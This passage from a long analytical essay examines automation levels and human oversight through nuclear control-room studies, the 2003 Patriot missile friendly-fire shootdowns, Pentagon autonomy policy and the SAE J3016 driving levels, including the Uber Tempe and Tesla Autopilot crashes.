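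*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, although it had been predicted to fall. More automation had no effect on their workload, or on their performance when something failed.

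The best objection in Wickens and colleagues' reply is that the experiment didn't test what happens when the procedure system breaks down or gives bad advice. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working, and a more capable system could well help a crew deal with a faulty valve as long as it works. The crews' results are still reassuring about ordinary plant faults, but they have little bearing on whether someone can take over from a failed machine.

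They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important different readings were. A crew member can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and freezing the simulation to ask would have tested that. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the fault, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did support the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) list them as support in the slides for their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, alongside the contrary result on awareness.

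In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and consider the question open.

The disagreement about the valve led to a wider one about what counts as a failure of automation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, uses three aviation safety events to argue against defining failure too narrowly. A machine can work as its designers intended in a situation they never planned for, and the operator still has to step in. The 2014 meta-analysis mentions such cases in its introduction, but its main measure of recovery covers only complete breakdowns. If people cope well with one failure and badly with another at the same level of automation, that level can't mark a general threshold.

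The 2018 slides describe three other simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. Researchers searched the performance data and recordings for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop, and gave the 17 probable cases they found to experts for closer study. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the predicted performance losses had not occurred. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, so one might have expected more trouble.

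A 2002 experiment in a different simulator found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, again with no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Participants didn't have to use the procedure system, however, and anyone who ignored it was working at a lower level of automation than the one assigned. That would make any difference between conditions harder to detect.

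A 1998 study raises doubts about whether anyone can assign a level of automation to complex work. Experts in the study had sorted six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long. They could justify almost any order, depending on the formula they used. A threshold for autonomy requires a stable order, which they could not establish from these records.

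### Can a level predict performance?

The 2018 journal debate was also about whether levels can predict performance at all. Kaber, whose position paper started it, accepted that individual experiments on levels gave inconsistent results. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he wanted researchers to develop finer-grained models that would predict performance better. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help, because every added distinction requires more data. The meta-analysis had only 18 experiments, far fewer than the number of possible profiles.

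In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) took a position closer to Kaber's, arguing that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others. Endsley also defended levels in her reply, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, though calling them a "key aspect" of design is a more modest claim than saying they give reliable predictions.

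The defenders' own additions also make a fixed threshold less likely. In 2021 slides hosted by NASA, Wickens suggests that transparency can reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail, because it helps operators keep track of the situation. If so, operators of two machines at the same level could be very differently prepared for a failure. The meta-analysis had looked for an effect of better displays and found none, though it had too few experiments to rule one out.

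More recent work on driving is mixed too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviews earlier studies. Some found that drivers of partly automated cars looked away from the road much more often, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Both results concern the attention a driver would need to take over, but neither directly shows how well she would do it.

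Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI systems meant to support a decision often automate it by accident. When the AI replaces a person's own analysis, that person may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. This argument still needs experimental confirmation. If they are right, the 2014 boundary comes too late for these systems, because the loss begins when the machine analyses the information. One could test this by giving some doctors an AI diagnosis, others a diagnosis with a recommended treatment, and a third group only the patient's records. After several cases, the AI would give a wrong answer in some trials and none in others. The two boundaries predict different results for the doctors given only a diagnosis.

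### What a few hours can't show

In most of these experiments, people learned a task, used the automation for a short time and then had to manage without it. Their skills had hardly any time to fade, so those who recovered badly had probably lost track of the current situation. Bainbridge also argued that operators lose skills they don't use, and testing that would mean following the same operators for months or years.

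Failures are also much more common in a laboratory than at work. Suppose an experiment includes one failure every half hour, while a plant's automation fails once in 2,000 hours, about a working year. Participants would encounter failures 4,000 times as often as the plant's operators. This gives them good reason to stay alert, so a short experiment may underestimate how badly people cope with a rare failure. Making failures rarer would solve this, but most participants would then finish the experiment without encountering one.

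Short experiments could also make people look worse than they would be at work. An operator who has used a machine for years may recognise its usual mistakes or notice an odd sound before the alarm goes off, which a student with two hours of training can't do. Experience could therefore help operators notice a failure even as lack of practice makes them worse at dealing with it, and a single score for recovery would combine these two effects.

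A plant's operators also change over time. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned those skills. Researchers can recruit people without manual experience, but these recruits would also differ from former manual operators in age and career, which would make the effect of automation hard to isolate. The cleanest comparison would have to begin before a plant was automated and continue until the people who remembered manual control had retired.

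## Patriot missile crews in 2003

When the US Army invaded Iraq in March 2003, it had used its Patriot air defence system for 19 years. Its crews therefore resembled the operators Bainbridge described much more closely than students in a laboratory did. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and a friendly fighter fired on a third battery.

### From a radar track to a launch

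A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the computer compares the object's flight with stored criteria for different weapons. The system also sends the object a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio signal, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A symbol on the screen then shows the crew how the computer has classified the object. The crew combines this with information from other sources and applies the rules of engagement.

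John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. This guidance changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles that came in too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement.

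Semi-automatic mode is at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the system acts only if a human approves. Automatic mode is at level 6, where the system acts unless a human vetoes the action, but it fits only the 2000 wording of that level. Under the 1978 wording, the human would have far more time to object than a crew facing a ballistic missile has.

### Three incidents

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them and received no reply to their identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. They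 had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen.

The crew didn't know that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Their battery could send encrypted IFF signals but had no codes loaded for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. If the crew had waited to fire, the symbol would probably have changed as the Tornado's path changed.

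In the second incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, covers the incident in one sentence of its public summary and doesn't describe what the crew saw or how long they had. The battery hadn't launched anything, so this failure falls outside a scale that ranks systems by who approves a launch.

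After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby to prevent firing. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit an American F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

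Earlier accounts are simpler. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) and the Defense Science Board both say that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 account, the track appeared where there was nothing. This account explains more, including why the missile hit an aircraft nobody had aimed at, but it comes from one insider writing 14 years afterwards.

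### What approval and veto left to the crews

The British summary doesn't specify which mode the Patriot crew was using when it shot down the Tornado, but it describes a crew that had to decide and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode. If a system becomes autonomous only once it acts unless a human vetoes it, the crew was using a tool. The crew's decision also affected the outcome, since a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. The crew understood the procedure and followed the rules, but had little idea how a friendly jet could produce that symbol.

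The F/A-18 case is harder to place. Automatic mode counts as autonomous if the line is drawn where a person can only veto a launch, but keeping the launchers on standby had restored a form of approval, because a person had to act before anything could fire. The tactical director had the authority to give that approval, and the launch depended on his order, but he didn't realize he was approving it. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

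He could still have stopped the engagement after the launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he didn't, arguing that he had enough evidence at the time. Hawley considers this hindsight. The board treated the veto as real control because it existed and worked, but Hawley asked whether someone with that training could be expected to use it in that minute.

### Fully trained, to a limited standard

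The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". Hawley quotes a US Army board that thought Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Both could be right, because a crew can complete its training without being taught to question the machine.

Patriot training concentrated on what the Army board called "rote drills". Crews practised procedures until they could do them quickly, and examiners passed them for doing so. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions in batteries and battalions. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information didn't reach the training courses. The prevailing advice was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. After the 1991 war the Army had also cut training and crew experience while relying more on automatic mode, the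 reverse of what Bainbridge advised.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US policy had required "positive human control" of such weapons for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials could consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

To question the computer's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew that shot it down would have needed to know how broad the computer's criteria were, and that an aircraft with broken IFF might meet them. They would also have needed another source of information and a doctrine that let them wait. Without these, they could do little in practice except agree with the computer. Giving them more authority wouldn't have helped, because they already had formal command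 of the launch.

Hawley's account is better evidence than an explanation devised after the event, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He reports that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened, though this praise comes to us through Hawley himself. His team also set out to explain how the Army had got into this position, and didn't reconstruct each operator's actions step by step. Crews with the same sort of training were right to trust the system when they engaged nine real ballistic missiles, all or nearly all successfully.

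### When a rare mistake becomes a common one

The system was rarely wrong about any particular aircraft, so trusting it could seem reasonable. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. But US units carried out only 11 engagements in total, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

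For a crew looking at a missile symbol, the second figure is more useful than the first, because even a very small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The 18 percent is only a rough guide to how often the symbol was wrong, because it leaves out any false alarms that crews ignored and comes from only 11 engagements. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles. The nine correct engagements were all against ballistic missiles, so the only "anti-radiation missile" that a US crew engaged was the Tornado.

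### How much of it was trust?

The inquiries give several explanations, and crew trust is only one of them.

| Explanation | Ministry of Defence, on the Tornado | Defense Science Board, on all three incidents | Hawley, on the two shootdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing identification signals | Two of eight contributory factors: the Tornado's faulty IFF and the battery's missing codes | The first of three shortfalls | In the background |
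| Classification rules | One factor: criteria too broad for the threat from Iraq | Part of the third shortfall: software that suited heavy missile attacks | Known errors that developers hadn't fully fixed |
| Poor links between units | One factor: a battery cut off from the wider air picture | The second shortfall | In the background |
| Crew trust | Part of one factor, on firing doctrine and training | Part of the third shortfall | Central, as automation bias that the Army's culture and training encouraged |

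The remaining British factors were the rules of engagement, the planning of air routes and the instructions for aircrew. One factor on the British list, "autonomous" battery operation, refers to a battery working without its usual links to headquarters, not to how much the computer did. Neither inquiry weighted its factors, so the share of the accident caused by trust is unknown.

The British inquiry found that a reply to the encrypted IFF signal would have prevented the engagement, but that a delay by the crew would only "probably" have done so. Faulty equipment and broad criteria explain why the screen was wrong, and trust helps explain why nobody caught the error. If Hawley's later version is correct, IFF can't explain both shootdowns, because a false track has no aircraft behind it to answer a signal.

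The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. That remedy falls short in the Tornado case because the crew was already making the decision. The Board's full report is classified, but Hawley quotes an extract that also recommends training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", which is closer to what the crew lacked.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody found out whether permission would have arrived in time.

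### The Defense Science Board gives up on levels

In July 2012, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The report was mainly about unmanned vehicles, and its objections were practical:

- Levels draw attention to the computer, when performance depends on how the computer and its operator work together.
- A system can be at several levels at once, because it carries out many functions at the same time and shares each one with people differently. The sharing also changes during a mission.
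- Developers had turned Sheridan's scale into a ladder to climb. He had meant it as a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment.
- Climbing the ladder produced machines with impressive functions that coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

The Board also complained that the armed services were wasting time and money on competing definitions. It proposed that designers instead examine which decisions people at each rank make, how this changes during a mission, and what drawbacks each new automatic function creates elsewhere, such as making a plan harder to revise.

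The F/A-18 incident supports the second objection. The batteries' computers were in automatic mode while their launchers needed a human order, and the tactical director could not have learned from any single level what his order would do. But the Board objects to levels as a plan for building machines. Its reading of Sheridan still allows people to use them to describe one function at one moment, and someone who had done that for the launchers on 2 April might have noticed the danger.

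The Board also wanted the military to make more use of autonomy, which affects how to read its advice. One of its complaints was that levels encouraged fears of machines beyond human control. It reassured commanders that people supervise every system to some degree, but Hawley's "warm body" would also fit that description.

### A line at selecting and engaging

Four months later the Pentagon issued a policy with a line of its own. Directive 3000.09, which it reissued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no numbered levels but defines three kinds of weapon:

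- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, provided the operator keeps the decision to select them.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

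By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised in automatic mode. The line between the two categories therefore falls between levels 5 and 6, but it depends heavily on what counts as selecting a target. The crew that fired on the Tornado selected it in the sense that they authorised the launch, but the computer had already picked it out and classified it. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the classification software under scrutiny even when a person gives the final order.

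The directive also requires weapons on both sides of the line to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP quotes it in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Depending on how strictly one reads "appropriate", this requirement could have allowed the 2003 arrangements or ruled them out, in either mode.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No public report of a new text had appeared by early October, so the 2023 definitions probably still applied. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published his questions to the Pentagon, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops.

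Targeting doctrine has already begun to move towards systems that act unless a human vetoes the action. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### Meaningful human control

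Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", a phrase meant to exclude cases where a person is merely present. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely with two conditions. They adapted these from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

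Their tracking condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A commander's reasons for using Patriot included destroying enemy missiles and sparing friendly aircraft. The system met the condition well enough when a ballistic missile was coming. It didn't respond to the need to spare friendly aircraft when an aircraft's IFF failed, or when interference looked like a missile. IFF faults were familiar from training exercises, so a system that relied on IFF to tell friends from enemies failed in a situation its users should have expected. This failure matters even if tracking can't require perfection, and even though thousands of friendly flights passed safely.

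The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The crews could meet the part about responsibility, but they didn't understand how the classification could fail, so none of them can be the person the condition requires.

The tracing condition might be met through someone outside the crews, because the person can be anywhere along the chain. Hawley understood the danger but had no say over how the Army used Patriot. An official who knew the test results and still approved automatic mode would be a better candidate, if there was one. Tracing would then succeed even though the crews were no better prepared, but the 2003 system would still lack meaningful human control because of its tracking failures. Switching from automatic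 to semi-automatic mode wouldn't have been enough to restore that control, since the crew that shot down the Tornado probably already had the power to approve firing.

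## The SAE driving levels and the line between Level 2 and Level 3

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire, but could barely judge what the computer showed them. Drivers of partly automated cars also have to supervise a machine, often for hours, and the scale for their cars is unusually clear about who must watch the road. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, has published this scale as J3016 since 2014. The latest version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). ISO's equivalent international text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was still current in September 2026, though under review.

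### The parts of driving

J3016 divides driving into parts and then assigns each part to a person or a system. It uses four terms to do this:

- The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road, planning a lane change and signalling. It leaves out choosing the destination and deciding when to travel.
- Object and event detection and response is the part of that task that involves noticing things and reacting to them. A driver does it when she sees a child at the kerb, recognises that the child may run out, and brakes.
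- Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. Someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop.
- The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system is for, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
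| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

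SAE levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car could have a Level 2 feature for motorways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking. Only features that do sustained driving work rank above Level 0, so automatic emergency braking is Level 0, as is basic cruise control that holds one speed regardless of traffic.

A feature's level is a poor guide to how difficult the driving is. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads in the rain needs much better technology. SAE acknowledges that it used one set of levels for simplicity, although who does the driving and under what conditions are separate questions. A description of a feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs to include its operational design domain as well as its level.

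### Who has to watch the road

The driver has to watch the road all the time at Level 2, but at Level 3 she can stop watching as long as she is ready to take over when the car signals her to. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 version, told SAE International's magazine that the committee had tried to draw "a very bright line" between the two levels. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that SAE's public chart marks the same division with two colours.

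The line between Level 2 and Level 3 is the sharpest threshold in any of the scales considered so far, because it depends on a yes-or-no question: whether a person has to supervise the driving. The 1978 list doesn't mark a threshold, and the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as selecting a target. J3016 also rules out fractional levels, so Wendling rejects the popular label "Level 2-Plus" and places a car at Level 2 if it does all the driving but sometimes gets it wrong, so that the driver has to keep paying attention.

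The line between Levels 2 and 3 concerns the person's attention more than their authority over the car. A Level 3 car must still give back control immediately when the person asks for it, while a Level 4 car may delay, for example until it has finished a tight bend or left a convoy of closely spaced vehicles. Someone who thinks a tool becomes autonomous when its user can no longer overrule it immediately would therefore put the threshold between Levels 3 and 4.

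Level 3 depends on a distinction between monitoring and being receptive. Under J3016, the person in a Level 3 car is expected to notice a request to take over the way people notice a fire alarm, without monitoring for it. She also has to notice obvious faults that the car may not report, such as a burst tyre. After requesting a takeover, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds.

The person who takes over does not have to be in the car. Wendling describes a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing into the opposite lane. If someone in a control room steers it past with a joystick, the vehicle is at Level 3. If that person sends instructions and the vehicle steers itself, it is at Level 4, though a passenger might not notice the difference.

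### The same car under two labels

Suppose two companies fit the same software to identical cars. The first company's manual tells drivers to watch the road at all times. The second company accepts the job of watching the road and tells drivers they can read, because the car will ask for help at least ten seconds before it needs any. On the same stretch of motorway in the same traffic, both cars slow down behind a lorry, pass it and return to their lane with identical steering and braking, yet the first car is at Level 2 and the second is at Level 3. If the second company also guaranteed that the car would always reach a safe stop by itself, the car would be at Level 4.

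The labels matter when the software fails to detect a mattress in the road. Spotting it was the driver's job in the first car but the system's job in the second, so she did nothing wrong by reading in the second car.

The second company couldn't honestly get the higher level just by rewriting the manual. It would have to design the system to do all the watching, and it should have good evidence that the system can. But J3016 provides no test that an outsider could use to check this. It says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that they reflect what the manufacturer intends the feature to do. If the car performs badly on a particular road, its level doesn't automatically change.

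The level doesn't change if the person fails to do her part. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still its "fallback-ready user", although she can't take over, and a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. J3016 is therefore a scale of assigned levels and deliberately leaves out the level in use.

SAE calls its level numbers nominal, meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking them, so Level 4 isn't better or more sophisticated than Level 2. This warning is useful for buyers, but the levels still run in order from systems that do none of the driving to systems that do all of it. Elsewhere, the same document describes "a step-wise progression through the levels".

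### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

J3016 advises against calling these systems autonomous. One reason is that people use the word inconsistently, sometimes only for Level 5 and sometimes for every level. Another is that a car relying on outside data may be cooperating with other systems instead of acting independently. SAE also points out that in law, autonomy means governing oneself, while even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

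J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the driving task, so a passenger in a Level 5 car still usually decides where to go. If being in charge means choosing the goal, the car is still her tool even though she never touches a control. In a taxi fleet, software may also choose routes and destinations, but J3016 treats these choices as serving purposes that the fleet's operator has set.

If autonomy instead means acting without a person's involvement, driving becomes autonomous at Level 3 or somewhere above it. Some US states define autonomous vehicles roughly this way. J3016 can't be used to decide which meaning is right, because its line between Level 2 and Level 3 depends only on whether a person has to watch the road.

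### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its full report, that an operator had been in the driver's seat for about 19 minutes.

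*Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Urbanism Next's summary of the agency's early findings, says the car's sensors first registered the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour. At that speed, the car was about 115 metres from her. The system did not conclude that it needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact, when the car was about 25 metres away. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to step in, but the system had no way to warn the operator that she needed to. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking.

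The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

Under J3016, a test car's level depends on how the finished system is meant to work. If Uber intended its finished system to work without a driver, the feature was Level 4 even during testing, and the need for a test driver to supervise it did not make it Level 2. The rule makes sense for describing a product under development, but it puts the car in this crash at a level where nobody has to watch the road, even though its safety that night depended on someone watching.

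The operator had working controls and the authority to brake. She didn't need special expertise to recognise a pedestrian, and six seconds would probably have been enough for an attentive person to do something. But she wasn't paying attention. Uber's test programme relied on operators staying attentive, which Sterz and colleagues doubted an ordinary person could do in a very similar job.

### Tesla's Autopilot

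Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so the driver should watch the road the whole time it is on. The NTSB found that one driver was not watching when his Tesla hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. According to ISHN's *Tesla driver relied too much on autopilot, crashed into fire truck*, the agency blamed his inattention, his overreliance on Autopilot, and Autopilot's design, which let him stop paying attention.

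The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It excluded about half for reasons such as insufficient data, leaving 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the crashes it examined more closely, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The regulator found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving it let them hand over.

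These figures show how supervision failed in particular crashes, but not how often it fails, because the regulator had no comparable count of the occasions when drivers noticed a hazard in time. The figures also don't prove that the same drivers would have been safer without Autopilot. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings and controls through a software update. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether that update was adequate.

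In August 2025, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a crash between Tesla and a driver, George McGee. McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

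The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation to the two victims' sides and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups object to any duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes another brief, in which the attorneys general of three states ask the court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the $42.6 million in compensation, which would reduce them to about $128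 million.

The verdict shows that a carmaker can't rely on a Level 2 label to put all the responsibility on the driver, although the jury wasn't interpreting J3016 and an appeal court may still reverse its decision. Under J3016, McGee was responsible for watching the road. The jury could agree with that and still conclude that Tesla should have made it harder for him to stop watching.

### Taking over and paying attention

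Studies of drivers help show whether people can do what Levels 2 and 3 require of them. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of cars at Level 2 or above. The 520 average takeover times in the analysis had a mean of about 2.7 seconds but ranged from less than one second to almost 20. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, and later when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

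An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) reports a test of 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. The car prompted them to take over when there was no emergency, so they could choose their own pace. The median response took about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, during which the car would have travelled about 800 metres. That driver might have reacted sooner in an emergency, but a Level 3 system has to allow for drivers who don't.

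A driver may also take hold of the wheel before she is driving well. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that people in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. Ten seconds' warning could therefore be enough for a driver to take control but not enough for her to drive normally. This resembles the wider finding that operators can be slow to recover when automation fails, although here the system signals the driver to take over.

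At Level 2 the driver shouldn't need a request to take over, since she should already be watching the road. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested whether drivers stay engaged in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). They lent ten people a Volvo with a Level 2 system for four weeks. At first, the system made little difference to how engaged the drivers were. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as when they drove manually. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the change over time suggests a short test could miss the problem.

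*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando and colleagues, 2021) studied 290 occasions when Tesla drivers on real roads switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked away from the road more before they took over than afterwards. Autopilot may not be the only reason for the difference, because people may take over when the traffic is getting difficult, and they would watch difficult traffic more closely in any car.

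### Objections to the levels

In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019), Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 list, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that the definition of Level 3 relies too heavily on people responding properly to a request to take over. Someone who is free to ignore the road may not understand the situation in time, and the definition doesn't require the automation to make up for that. They consider improvements, including letting the system act when the person fails to.

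J3016 does allow a Level 3 car to stop in its lane if nobody responds, but it treats this as a function of the vehicle rather than part of what makes the driving system Level 3. The UN regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems requires the car to begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request starts. This requirement meets much of Inagaki and Sheridan's objection, but J3016 doesn't include it.

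Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe criticise the whole scale in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). They argue that it presents progress as a gradual transfer of work from the driver to the car, with Level 5 as the goal, and so hides the roads, maps, rules and other people that automated driving depends on. The vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, for example, can't continue without someone in a control room. J3016 does mention remote assistants and operating conditions, but someone who hears only "Level 4" learns almost nothing about them.

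SAE's defenders can reply that the levels assign roles and were never meant to measure attention. The levels are still useful when a driver performs her role badly, because they show what she should have done. Wendling calls J3016 a convention that "could be other than it is", and argues that people couldn't have these disputes without its vocabulary. She stresses that it is a standard for engineers, not the general public. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, add that successive versions have paid more attention to human roles, fleets and remote assistance.

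This reply works well against anyone who blames J3016 because drivers look at their phones. It works less well against Inagaki and Sheridan, who doubt that people can reliably fill the role, because defining a role clearly doesn't make people able to fill it. And if the levels only assign roles, they can't be used to determine whether a particular driver is still in charge of a particular car.

### The line in British law

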